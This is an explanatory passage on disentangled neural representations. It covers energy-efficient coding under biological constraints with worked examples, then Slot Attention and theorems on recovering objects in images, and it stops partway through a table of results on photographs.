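Most prefrontal neurons mix variables, but some cells elsewhere in the brain seem to follow only one. In the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, a grid cell fires whenever a rat crosses a point of an imaginary hexagonal lattice on the floor. An object-vector cell fires when the rat is at a particular distance and direction from an object. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) explain such cells by two constraints: a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, and both firing and connections use energy. They proved that, under certain conditions, the code that uses the least energy gives each variable its own neurons.

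### Why mixing can cost more

Suppose a ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a square table, and its coordinates *x* and *y* both run from −1 to 1. A firing rate cannot be negative, so a neuron that represents a coordinate must add a constant to it. The energy used in firing is the mean squared activity, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean.

If each variable has its own neuron, the outputs are *x* + 1 and *y* + 1. Each coordinate has variance 1/3, so each neuron uses 1/3 + 1² = 4/3 units of energy, and the pair uses 8/3.

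Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2. These also have variance 1/3, but each falls to −√2 in one corner of the table. Each neuron therefore needs an offset of √2 and uses 1/3 + 2 = 7/3 units of energy, so the pair uses 14/3. The connections that read out the ball's position use the same energy in both cases, because a rotation does not change the sum of the squared weights. Separate neurons use less energy only because they need smaller offsets.

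Whittington and colleagues proved this for any number of independent variables with the same variance and the same symmetric range. A neuron that combines *x* and *y* with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ needs an offset of |*w*₁| + |*w*₂|. Its square exceeds the sum of the squares of two separate offsets, *w*₁² + *w*₂², by 2|*w*₁*w*₂|, which is zero only if one of the weights is zero. In their second theorem, the network receives a linear mixture of the variables and must reproduce it. The result still holds if the variables have perpendicular effects of equal size on the data and the total size of the read-out weights is fixed.

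### Range instead of independence

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that variables need not be independent for neurons to separate them. The mixed code used more energy because the ball could reach the corners, where both coordinates are extreme at once.

If the ball is instead confined to the diamond |*x*| + |*y*| ≤ 1, both coordinates still run from −1 to 1 and are uncorrelated, but they are never extreme together. Each has variance 1/6, so separate neurons use 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 7/3 units of energy. The mixed variables go no lower than −1/√2, so the mixed neurons use 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 4/3 units.

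Correlation alone does not have this effect. Suppose the ball is anywhere on the square table half the time and somewhere on the diagonal *x* = *y* the other half. The coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, but the ball still reaches all four corners, so the offsets stay the same. The energies are again 8/3 and 14/3.

| Where the ball can be | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the square | 8/3 | 14/3 |
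| Only in the diamond | 7/3 | 4/3 |
| Anywhere on the square, but often on the diagonal | 8/3 | 14/3 |

The general theorem gives an exact test for any finite data set, provided the code is linear and reconstructs the variables perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues calculate an ellipse from the variables' lowest values and covariances. The code that uses the least energy separates the variables if and only if this ellipse lies within the convex hull of the data, the shape that a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose.

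For uncorrelated variables that run from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not the diamond. Mixing would use less energy only if the square's corners were trimmed past a regular octagon, which has about 17% less area than the square. On a round table, the circle coincides with the edge and every rotation uses the same energy. Correlation stretches the ellipse towards the corners that the ball rarely visits, but never beyond them, so data that reach every corner always favour separation.

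The diamond is also a square table turned by 45 degrees, and the "mixed" neurons measure the ball's position along the table's edges. The preferred variables depend on where the ball can go, as in the example of the ball on the field, where the assumption that all combinations occur determined the factors. A person might find these variables natural, but the programmer used different ones to generate the data.

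### Nonlinear codes

Both theorems assume that each neuron's activity is a linear function of the variables, plus an offset. The published version of Whittington and colleagues' second theorem did not state this assumption. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, Whittington and colleagues added the assumption and gave a counterexample showing why it is necessary.

The counterexample uses the square table and the two rotated variables, *u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *v* = (*x* − *y*)/√2. One neuron fires in proportion to *u* when it is positive and is silent otherwise, and another does the same for −*u*. Two more neurons encode *v* in the same way. None of them needs an offset, so the cost is just the mean of *u*² + *v*², or 2/3. The best linear code with equally large read-out weights costs 4/3. (This is half of the earlier 8/3 because larger read-out weights allow weaker activity.)

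Splitting *x* and *y* into positive and negative parts also requires an energy of 2/3. So in this example, separating the variables saves no energy once neurons can respond nonlinearly. Networks with ReLU units can respond this way, so the theorems do not guarantee that they will separate any variables.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when such splitting saves energy for a single variable. Neurons in the retina, for example, are often split into ON and OFF types, which respond to increases and decreases in light. Splitting saves energy unless the variable is zero often enough. Suppose a lamp is sometimes off and otherwise equally likely to have any brightness up to its maximum. By their formula, if the lamp is off less than 3/7 of the time, the code that uses the least energy has some neurons for bright light and others for dim light. Each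 neuron is still readable, but no single neuron encodes the whole variable.

### What the simulations found

The evidence for nonlinear networks comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained autoencoders on 50 observed numbers generated from six independent factors, mixed either linearly or nonlinearly. In both cases, individual latent variables came to follow individual factors only when the training included all three constraints: non-negativity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. In supervised networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the data were linear, but only the later layers did when the data were nonlinear.

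A sparsity penalty on the sum of the activities, instead of the sum of their squares, left the factors mixed, even though many researchers associate sparsity with interpretable neurons.

Dorrell and colleagues tested whether range or independence matters more. In one linear experiment, removing a single critical data point turned a separated code into a mixed one, as the theorem predicts. They then trained a nonlinear network on 9-by-9 images with one lit pixel to identify which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in the region it was. They made these two variables dependent in three ways: removing combinations from a corner of their joint range, removing combinations along the diagonal, and repeating some combinations more often. For the same amount of statistical dependence, removing a corner caused much more mixing than the other two changes. Removing only the outermost combination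 was not enough to cause mixing.

A nonlinear autoencoder with three factors showed the same pattern, and so did an image model trained on six of the factors in Isaac3D. The image model was Hsu and colleagues' quantized autoencoder, which Dorrell and colleagues regard as the natural machine-learning counterpart of their constraints. It has strong weight decay but no non-negativity constraint, so the experiment is evidence that range matters for images, but it doesn't test the biological constraints themselves.

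Recurrent networks, which update their activity at each moment from its previous value, give a less obvious example. Suppose a network must produce two waves, cos(*t*) and cos(2*t*). When the second is at its lowest value, −1, the first is always 0, so the two never reach their minimums together. Dorrell and colleagues proved that a linear network should mix two waves if one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other, and separate them if the ratio is irrational. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, they proved separation only in special cases but found it in simulations. Nonlinear recurrent networks behaved the same way.

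### Space and reward in the entorhinal cortex

Two 2019 studies seemed to conflict on whether grid cells encode only position. Charlotte Boccara and her colleagues found that the lattice warped towards rewarded places, so the cells' activity depended on both position and reward. William Butler and his colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice but the code remained purely spatial.

Whittington and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in the tasks. In their simulations, non-negative neurons formed separate populations resembling grid cells and object-vector cells when objects appeared in different places in different environments. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the firing patterns of the grid-like cells warped towards them. Without the non-negativity constraint, the neurons did not form separate populations.

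However, independence cannot explain the conflicting recordings, because reward and position were dependent in both experiments. Even in Butler's experiment, some places were much more likely to hold a reward than others. Dorrell and colleagues point out that Butler's animals alternated between searching for randomly placed rewards and visiting specific rewarded places, so every combination of position and reward could occur. In Boccara's experiment, the possible reward locations stayed fixed for the whole day, which ruled out some combinations.

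They trained linear recurrent networks on a simplified version of the task rather than reanalysing the recordings. An agent moved around a three-by-three grid room and had to report its position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in a random place, and in the rest it was in one of two fixed places. The neurons kept position and reward separate as the proportion of rooms with fixed reward places rose, and mixed them only when every room used the fixed places.

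This matches both experiments, but their results were already known when the theory was developed. A stronger test would vary only the proportion of sessions with random rewards and record what happens to the grid cells. The sharp change at 100% depends on the networks reconstructing everything accurately, which real brains probably do not do.

According to the theory, neurons may also appear to have mixed selectivity because a variable is missing from the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron followed one object. When the researchers left the third object out of their analysis, the neurons that followed it appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two. Some neurons that seem mixed in real recordings may therefore follow a single variable that nobody measured. Unmeasured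 variables probably don't account for all the mixing in the prefrontal cortex, where combinations of variables are useful for the task itself.

### As a training penalty

A developer can add these constraints to almost any network. Whittington and colleagues minimise

loss = prediction error + *b*₁ Σ max(−*a*, 0) + *b*₂ Σ *a*² + *b*₃ Σ *W*²

where *a* stands for the activities, *W* for the weights, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ for the strengths of the penalties. The first penalty discourages negative activity and is unnecessary if the neurons use ReLU. The third prevents the network from shrinking all its activities and making up for this with enormous weights. Since ReLU and weight decay are already standard, the only unusual ingredient is the penalty on activity.

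Whittington and colleagues tried a version of this on 3DShapes and dSprites, using a VAE with non-negative means and a penalty on the decoder's weights. The KL term replaced the activity penalty. MIG scores were generally higher than those of their beta-VAEs and competitive with published results, and the model still reconstructed the images accurately. But a VAE also has a diagonal posterior, which can separate factors by itself, so this experiment does not show how much the new constraints contribute.

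Hsu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding the constraints to a plain autoencoder. Its average modularity over four image data sets rose from 0.39 to 0.54, still below beta-VAE's 0.59 and the quantized autoencoder's 0.76.

More recent work has concentrated on quantization. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, combined it with a penalty on total correlation and did at least as well as the other methods they tested, including the biologically constrained autoencoder. *Tripod* (2024) combined three inductive biases and reached an average modularity of 0.78. The exact scores are uncertain, because *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) reports a modularity of about 0.8 for the quantized autoencoder on 3DShapes, while the autoencoder's designers had reported 0.95.

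Images also violate the theorems' assumption that variables have perpendicular effects on the data. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends the linear theory to variables whose effects are not perpendicular, such as a lamp's brightness and an object's reflectance. The penalty on weights then pulls the codes for the two variables together or pushes them apart, which can cause or prevent mixing, depending on the data.

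For an agent's world model, the most important prediction concerns variables that never take their extreme values together. A phone's battery level and the time since its last charge are rarely both low, so a neuron that adds them needs only a small offset to stay non-negative, and a penalty on energy may favour it. A person would then have to compare several neurons to find out how full the battery is. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would still lack cases where both are low.

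Adding a few examples of the missing combination may not be enough either. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on the four corners of a square, one of which made up only 1% of the data. The network separated the two variables when the penalty on reconstruction errors was strong, but with a weaker penalty it mixed them and made errors on the rare corner. Similarly, if a robot pressed the refrigerator's light switch once with the door open, its data would show that the door and the light can vary separately. Training might still mix the two, because the penalty for getting one rare example wrong could be smaller than the energy saved by mixing them.

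## Slot Attention on synthetic scenes

The methods covered so far describe a whole scene with one flat list of variables. This can work for a single sprite or face, but it causes problems when an image contains several objects, even if each variable is easy to interpret. Slot Attention, a 2020 method, learns to give each object its own vector without any labels. It separates the objects in simple synthetic scenes almost perfectly, and later theorems partly explain why.

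### Why one vector is not enough

Suppose a network has four variables that measure how much red, blue, ball and box there is in an image. All four are 1 for a red ball next to a blue box, and also for a blue ball next to a red box. Each variable has a clear meaning and is independent of the others, but together they don't show which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call this the binding problem. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2022) uses an older name, the "superposition catastrophe", which refers to the descriptions of the objects being superimposed.

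Reserving the first half of the list for one object and the second half for the other would solve this, but the network then needs a rule for which object comes first. When two identical balls sit at opposite ends of a turning rod, the image after half a turn is the same as at the start, so the encoder must return the same list. But if the first half of the list had followed one ball throughout, it would now hold the opposite position. The two halves must therefore swap at some point, even though the image changes smoothly. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) call this the responsibility problem in *Mechanistic Independence*. Ordinary networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate such a jump.

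Klaus Greff and his colleagues proposed three requirements for a representation that avoids these problems. Each object should have its own vector, all the vectors should use the same format, and the properties within each vector should be disentangled. Slot models are designed to meet the first two requirements, but they don't necessarily meet the third.

### How Slot Attention works

Two earlier models, MONet and IODINE, had separated objects without labels. MONet finds objects one at a time. At each step, a segmentation network picks out a region from the part of the image that remains, and a VAE encodes that region. IODINE starts with a guess for all the slots and improves it over several rounds. In each round, it decodes the slots, compares the result with the image pixel by pixel, and uses the errors to update the slots.

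Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, replaced this repeated decoding with a cheaper loop inside the encoder:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors that include information about their position.
2. The program draws *K* starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it learns during training.
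3. For every grid position and every slot, it computes a score. This is the dot product of the two vectors after learned linear transformations, divided by the square root of their length.
4. At each position, a softmax turns the scores of all the slots into shares that add up to 1.
5. Each slot takes the mean of the features at all positions, weighted by its shares.
6. A small recurrent network combines this mean with the slot's previous value to produce its new value.
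7. The program repeats steps 3 to 6, usually for three rounds in total.
8. A decoder draws each slot separately, as a full picture and a score for every pixel. A second softmax turns these scores into masks, and the program adds up the pictures, weighted by their masks.

Training adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference between the result and the original image.

The softmax in step 4 makes the slots compete. The share of slot *k* at a given position is

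share = exp(score of slot *k*) / Σ exp(score of slot *j*)

where the sum covers all the slots. Suppose three slots have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at one pixel. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first slot's score rises to 3, its share grows to 0.84 and the others shrink to 0.11 and 0.04, although their own scores have not changed. In the usual form of attention, the softmax runs across the positions, so each slot could attend to the same object without affecting the others. Locatello and colleagues tried this and found that it made the results much worse.

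A small example shows how the loop separates two objects. Suppose half of the pixels are red, with the features (1, 0), and half are blue, with the features (0, 1). Let the score be five times the dot product, and let each slot take its weighted mean as its new value. Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). At a red pixel, their scores are 3 and 2, which gives A a share of 0.73. At a blue pixel, A's share is 0.27. Slot A therefore moves to (0.73, 0.27), then to (0.91, 0.09) and then to (0.98, 0.02), while slot B moves towards blue. The starting values are random because if both slots started at (0.5, 0.5), every share would be 0.5 and the slots would stay identical.

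*When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the method as a learned version of soft *k*-means, a standard algorithm that groups data points around movable centres. When Locatello and colleagues removed the learned parts, leaving little more than *k*-means, the segmentation score on one data set fell from 98.8% to 75.5%.

All the slots start from the same distribution and go through the same networks, so any slot can hold any object, and reordering the initial slots only reorders the result. This avoids the turning rod problem, because no slot has to represent the "first" ball.

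### Scores on three data sets

Locatello and colleagues tested the method on three collections of synthetic images. CLEVR contains rendered balls, cubes and cylinders on a plain surface, and the version used here, CLEVR6, has at most six objects per image. Multi-dSprites has two to five coloured shapes that can overlap, and Tetrominoes has three Tetris pieces on a black background. The FG-ARI scores, in percent, with standard deviations over five seeds, were:

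| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 99.5 ± 0.2 |
| IODINE | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 76.7 ± 5.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
| MONet | 96.2 ± 0.6 | 90.4 ± 0.8 | – |
| Ordinary network with ordered slots | 60.4 ± 6.6 | 60.3 ± 1.8 | 25.1 ± 34.3 |

The last row shows how much competition between interchangeable slots contributes, since that model had the same kind of decoder but computed its slots in a fixed order. On eight graphics processors, Slot Attention took about 24 hours to train on CLEVR6, compared with about seven days for IODINE.

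A model trained on scenes with up to six objects could also separate up to ten objects when the researchers raised the number of slots from 7 to 11. More iterations of the attention loop helped, especially in crowded scenes.

Slot Attention typically spreads a uniform background over all the slots instead of giving it a slot of its own. The FG-ARI scores don't reflect this weakness because the metric ignores the background. In one experiment with 11 slots, the model learned to put the background in a separate slot in only one of five training runs. Locatello and colleagues think spreading the background doesn't harm the separation of objects, but a metric such as mBO would penalise masks that include a lot of background.

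The model can sometimes work without colour. It still scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, but only 69.4% on white shapes against a black background, about the same as earlier methods. When two white shapes overlap, only their outline shows where one ends and the other begins.

### Slot numbers, seeds and textures

Researchers choose the number of slots in advance. Locatello and colleagues used seven for CLEVR6, six for Multi-dSprites and four for Tetrominoes, one more than the largest number of objects in each dataset. Too few slots would force two objects to share one. Extra slots are less of a problem because the model can leave them empty, but training with 11 slots on CLEVR6 made the segmentation slightly worse. A rough upper limit on the number of objects is therefore enough, though setting it still requires some knowledge of the data. The issue is still open. *MetaSlot* (2025)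 aims to remove the fixed number of slots, and *When Slots Compete* merges slots during training.

Results can also depend on the seed. One of the five runs on Tetrominoes split the images into stripes instead of objects, and Locatello and colleagues left it out of the average in their table. They point out that such failures are easy to detect without labels because the reconstruction error is much higher. This is an advantage over beta-VAE and similar methods, for which no label-free quantity reliably identified the good runs.

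Slot Attention can divide an image into stripes because nothing in the method defines an object. Locatello and colleagues state that it does not distinguish between grouping by object, colour or image region, and that only the training task pushes it towards objects. In simple scenes, using one slot per object is an efficient way to rebuild the image, since a few numbers can describe a plain red ball.

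Textures remove much of this advantage. A few numbers cannot describe a patterned ball on a patterned floor in detail, so the model may reduce its error more by dividing the image into patches of similar colour than into objects. Locatello and colleagues expected the method to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites ClevrTex, a 2021 benchmark of CLEVR-like scenes with textured objects and backgrounds, as part of the evidence that many object-centric methods break down in more realistic settings. The near-perfect scores on CLEVR are therefore weak evidence about performance on natural photographs, for which later methods changed the training objective.

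### What other programs can read from the slots

Even if a slot's mask covers the right pixels, its vector may not contain useful information. To test whether it does, Dittadi and colleagues trained 250 models on five synthetic data sets, using Slot Attention, MONet and two other object-centric methods, with ordinary VAEs for comparison. They froze each model and trained a small network to predict an object's properties, such as colour, shape and position, from a single slot. Because the order of the slots is arbitrary, they used a matching algorithm to pair slots with objects so that the total error was smallest.

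The predictions were accurate in most cases, and better for models that segmented the images well. Each VAE encoded an image as a single vector at least about as large as all the slots combined, but predictions from these vectors were generally worse, though not always by much. Larger prediction networks often did little to close the gap. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the VAEs contain the information in a less accessible form. They also caution that the comparison is difficult, because a network using a VAE's vector has to predict all the objects at once.

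FG-ARI correlated strongly with reconstruction error, so researchers could choose good models without labels on these data sets. This may not hold for harder images. In related experiments with complex textures, three of the same researchers found that FG-ARI still correlated with accurate property predictions, but reconstruction error did not.

The team then changed the test images in ways absent from the training data. In some, they gave one object a new colour, redrew it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to a scene of familiar shapes. The models generally still separated the objects, although a new style sometimes lowered the scores moderately and Slot Attention had trouble on Tetrominoes. Predictions of the other objects' properties stayed almost as accurate as before, as one would hope with separate slots, but predictions for the altered or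 added object were often much worse. Retraining the prediction network on altered images hardly helped, so the slot itself must have lost information.

Changes to the whole scene had more varied effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square or adding more objects to CLEVR made little difference to the segmentation, but cropping the image to its central two-thirds and enlarging it often made the segmentation much worse. All these changes made property predictions worse, and retraining only partly restored them.

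These results support the idea that slots isolate objects from one another. But the prediction networks were trained on 10,000 images with labelled properties, so the study shows that the slots contain information about those properties, not that a person could find it. Dittadi and colleagues deliberately did not require the properties within a slot to be disentangled. They note that disentangling is difficult even for images with a single object.

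### When each pixel depends on one object

"Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention" did not prove that the method would find objects. Brady and colleagues gave the first theorem on when this is possible in principle. Like the theorems about perpendicular effects, it restricts how the generator turns factors into pixels, but it concerns recovering whole objects rather than single factors. It makes two assumptions.

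The first is compositionality, which means that in any given scene, each pixel depends on at most one object. If nudging the ball's properties changes a pixel, nudging the box's properties must not change it. The pixels that belong to the ball can differ from scene to scene, so objects can move.

The second is irreducibility, which means that an object cannot be split into independent parts. Brady and colleagues measure this with the rank of the Jacobian, which counts the independent ways a set of pixels can change. If a ball varies in position and brightness, each half can change in two independent ways. The whole ball can also change in only two ways, because the same two numbers control both halves. Since the whole has rank 2 and the halves' ranks add up to 4, the halves are dependent. If a slot held both a ball and a box with two properties each, its rank would be 4, equal to the sum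 of the parts, so the slot would contain two objects. By this definition, a cup and saucer glued together are a single object, because one position controls both.

Now suppose the scene contains a ball and a box with two properties each, and a model describes it with two slots of two numbers each. The model rebuilds every image perfectly, and its own decoder is also compositional. The proof that each slot must hold one object comes down to counting:

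1. If one slot drew both the ball and the box, it would need four numbers, but it has only two.
2. If the model split the ball between the slots, the two parts together would need more than two numbers, because irreducibility means that they share information and each slot has to store its own copy.
3. The box needs at least two numbers as well, so the total would exceed the four that are available.

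The model therefore recovers the objects up to their order and an invertible change within each slot. Brady and colleagues assume that every combination of property values can occur, but they allow the objects to be statistically dependent, which is sensible because a scene with a coffee cup is more likely to contain a table.

They defined a contrast to measure violations of compositionality. For each pixel and each pair of slots, they multiplied the sizes of the pixel's responses to the two slots, then added up all the products. A pixel that responds with strength 0.5 to one slot and 0.2 to another contributes 0.1, while a pixel that responds to only one slot contributes nothing.

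Brady and colleagues trained 180 models on artificial data that satisfied the theorem's assumptions. As predicted, models with low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the true slots. They then trained Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four sprites. None of these methods minimises the contrast directly, but runs with lower contrast and lower reconstruction error tended to separate the objects better.

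### When the image is a sum of objects

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, use a weaker assumption. Several objects may affect the same pixel, as long as their effects add up:

*f*(*z*) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + …

Here *z*₁ is the block of variables for the first object, and *f*₁ is the picture it contributes. Each learned block corresponds to one object if the true generator and the learned decoder both have this form, the model reconstructs the images perfectly, and some further conditions hold.

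Two balls that only move up and down show why. Their heights are *z*₁ and *z*₂, and a model has rotated them by 45 degrees into *u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. If the model's decoder is additive, the effect of changing *u* cannot depend on *v*, so the mixed second derivative must be zero at every pixel. For the rotated variables it is

∂²*f*/∂*u*∂*v* = (*f*₁″ − *f*₂″)/2

At the edge of the first ball, *f*₁″ is generally not zero but *f*₂″ is, so an additive decoder cannot use the rotated variables. If the generator were linear, both second derivatives would be zero everywhere and additivity would not rule out the mixture. The theorem therefore requires the generator to be sufficiently nonlinear. It places few restrictions on the distribution of the factors, which can be strongly dependent, but the set of their possible values must be connected.

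Additive decoders can also draw combinations that never occurred in training. Lachapelle and colleagues trained models on images of two balls whose heights ran from 0 to 1, but left out every image in which both balls were above 0.5. An additive decoder had learned to draw the first ball high and the second ball high in separate images, and it could draw both high at once by adding the two parts. An ordinary decoder could not. The table shows how well the learned variables matched the true positions, as a percentage averaged over 10 runs. The first two rows use a rank correlation and the others the share of variance explained:

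| Test | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights, combinations seen in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Heights, both balls high | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Positions in two dimensions, independent | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Positions in two dimensions, dependent | 99.9 | 78.1 |

This agrees with Montero and colleagues' finding that disentangled variables alone do not enable ordinary decoders to draw new combinations. Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that the decoder must be restricted too. But their restriction would not have solved Montero and colleagues' task, which was to draw a familiar shape in a new place. Shape and position belong to the same object, and a picture of a square on the right is not the sum of a picture of its shape and a picture of its position.

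An additive decoder also gets some new combinations wrong. If both balls are in the same place, it adds their brightnesses, whereas in a real image the nearer ball hides the other. Lachapelle and colleagues removed such images from their two-dimensional data.

For a person to read the slots, the encoder must also handle new combinations of objects. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved that autoencoders can do this if the decoder has a suitable structure and the encoder is consistent with it, meaning that the encoder recovers the slots the decoder used to generate an image. They confirmed the result on synthetic images.

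### Allowing objects to interact

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) proposed a principle that covers both earlier theorems. Properties of the same object can interact in more complicated ways than properties of different objects. They made this precise using mixed derivatives. In the strictest case, no pixel responds to two objects. In the next, pixels can respond to two objects but all mixed second derivatives are zero, which gives Lachapelle and colleagues' sums. If only the mixed third derivatives have to be zero, products are possible too. For example, the brightness of an object behind tinted glass is the light from the object, *a*, times the share the glass lets through, *b*. The mixed second derivative of *ab* is 1, but all its third derivatives are zero.

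Matthes and colleagues simplified this principle and placed it in a larger family of conditions, which they call mechanistic independence. Two of the new conditions concern which pixels each variable affects. Mutual non-inclusion allows the sets of pixels that two objects' variables affect to overlap, but neither set can contain the other. The sparsity gap requires the true division into objects to give a Jacobian with fewer non-zero entries than any false division does.

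Suppose two objects with one variable each affect 100 pixels each, and 20 of these pixels are shared. The true description has 200 non-zero entries. A false description might keep the first variable and replace the second with a mixture of both, which would normally affect 180 pixels. Even if the two effects cancelled on every shared pixel, 160 would remain, for a total of 260, so the true description is sparser. With 60 shared pixels, the same cancellation would leave only 80, for a total of 180, and the false description could be sparser. When each object has a single variable, the condition holds as long as less than half of each object's pixels are shared. Matthes and colleagues say there is no similarly simple rule for objects with several variables.

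The discussion by Matthes and colleagues makes it possible to compare the assumptions on common visual effects:

| Assumption | Partial occlusion | Shadows and reflections | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel depends on one object | violated | violated | violated |
| The image is a sum of objects | generally violated | generally violated | allowed if colours add exactly and light does not bend |
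| No variable's pixels contain those of another object's variable | allowed | allowed, unless an object is visible only in its reflection | violated if an object lies wholly behind a tinted pane |
| The true description is the sparsest | allowed if the overlap is small | allowed if the overlap is small | allowed if the overlap is small |

Occlusion violates the first assumption only at the border between two objects. Inside the border, each pixel shows only the nearer object. At the border, moving either object changes the pixel. Shadows are worse because a ball's position can affect a large area of the box behind it.

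The weaker assumptions are more realistic but harder to use. Matthes and colleagues state that the sparsity gap is intractable to optimise and that calculating derivatives beyond the second order is infeasible in practice. They tried Brady and colleagues' contrast as a substitute for the sparsity gap on artificial data with different amounts of overlap. It worked well when the overlap was small, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often when there was more overlap. So even where a theorem guarantees that the objects are recoverable, training may not find them.

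### Whether Slot Attention satisfies the theorems

Slot Attention does not strictly satisfy the conditions of either of the first two theorems. Its decoder lets every slot influence every pixel, because it produces the masks with a softmax over the scores of all the slots. If the ball's slot has a mask score of 0 at some pixel and the box's slot has −5, the ball gets 99% of the pixel. If the box then moves in front and its score rises to 2, the ball's share falls to 12%, even though the ball hasn't changed. The softmax lets the decoder draw one object in front of another, but it also means the image is not a sum of independent parts. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such masks, and hope that the simpler case still helps to explain them.

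When the masks are close to 0 or 1, each pixel depends almost entirely on one slot, so a well-trained model may come close to compositionality. Experiments by Brady and colleagues suggest that this happens to some extent. It is unclear why training should lead to compositionality, since the reconstruction error does not reward it directly.

The size of the slots is a more serious mismatch. The counting argument works only if the model has exactly as many numbers as the objects have properties. Brady and colleagues' sprites had five properties each, but each slot had 16 numbers, and spare capacity like this is common in practice. They found that slots also contained some information about other objects. The decoder probably ignored this information, so the masks still looked clean. A person or program that reads the ball's slot directly could therefore pick up traces of the box, which FG-ARI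 and mBO would not detect.

Identical objects are a further difficulty because they violate the assumption of both theorems that different factor values give different images. If two identical balls change places, the image stays the same, so no encoder can recover which ball is which. This ambiguity is probably harmless for slots, whose order has no meaning, and Brady and colleagues expect that their theorem can be adapted. Matthes and colleagues' version already covers some generators that are not fully invertible.

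### Separating objects is not separating properties

The theorems guarantee at most that each slot describes one object. They allow any invertible change within a slot, including one that mixes all the object's properties. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of two balls that move in two dimensions. One model might store each ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and another might store the sum and difference of those coordinates. Both models separate the balls perfectly, but the second entangles each ball's coordinates.

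The assumptions that make objects recoverable do little to separate an object's properties. Irreducibility requires the parts of an object to share information, and an object's properties usually affect the same pixels. A ball's colour and size both change the pixels near its edge, and the effect of one depends on the other, so neither compositionality nor additivity can separate them. Doing so requires another approach, such as perpendicular effects, side information from video, or an architecture that divides each slot into blocks for different properties. For example, *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) uses a variant called Invariant Slot Attention to separate an object's identity from its pose.

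The slots' common format reduces the work of labeling what each number represents. If someone finds that the fifth number in one slot tracks size, the same label should apply to every slot, because the same decoder decodes them all. With a flat list, someone would have to label each object's variables separately.

But interchangeable slots also make it more important that a program can read an object's properties from its slot. The ball may be in slot 2 for one image and slot 5 for the next, or even change slots when the program processes the same image again with different random starting values. A program that has to act on the red ball therefore cannot just use slot 2. It has to find the slot that contains something red and round, so it must be able to read colour and shape from the numbers in each slot.

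## Object discovery in natural images

Slot Attention separates plain balls and cubes almost perfectly, but it finds hardly any objects in photographs. Newer slot models do much better because they learn to rebuild the output of a pretrained network instead of the pixels. The regions they find then depend on which parts of a picture the pretrained network represents as similar, and those regions don't always match what people call an object.

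### What goes wrong on photographs

Yang and Yang (2022), in *Promising or Elusive?*, trained Slot Attention, MONet, IODINE and an older method on synthetic images and on photographs from three collections: YCB (small objects used in robotics research), ScanNet (indoor scenes) and COCO (everyday scenes). The photographs were easier than usual because the researchers kept only images with two to six objects and painted the background black.

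Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, extended the study and published detailed scores. Their main measure, average precision (AP), counts a predicted mask as correct only if its intersection over union with a true mask exceeds 0.5. It falls when a model misses objects or produces surplus masks. The scores, in percent, were:

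| Method | CLEVR | YCB | ScanNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 91.7 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| IODINE | 82.8 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| MONet | 39.0 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 11.8 |
| Mask R-CNN (supervised) | 98.2 | 62.9 | 41.4 | 46.0 |

With the real backgrounds restored, Slot Attention scored 0.0 on both YCB and COCO. The comparison with Mask R-CNN is unfair because that model had already learned from COCO's labels, but Mask R-CNN's results show that the small images contained enough information to find many of the objects.

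Yang and Yang identified four properties that make objects in photographs harder to separate than synthetic ones. Their colours vary more within each object, their outlines are less regular, different objects in an image have more similar colours, and their sizes differ more. To test whether these properties caused the failure, the researchers removed them from the photographs and trained the models again. Slot Attention's AP changed as follows:

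| Change to the photographs | YCB | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 0.8 |
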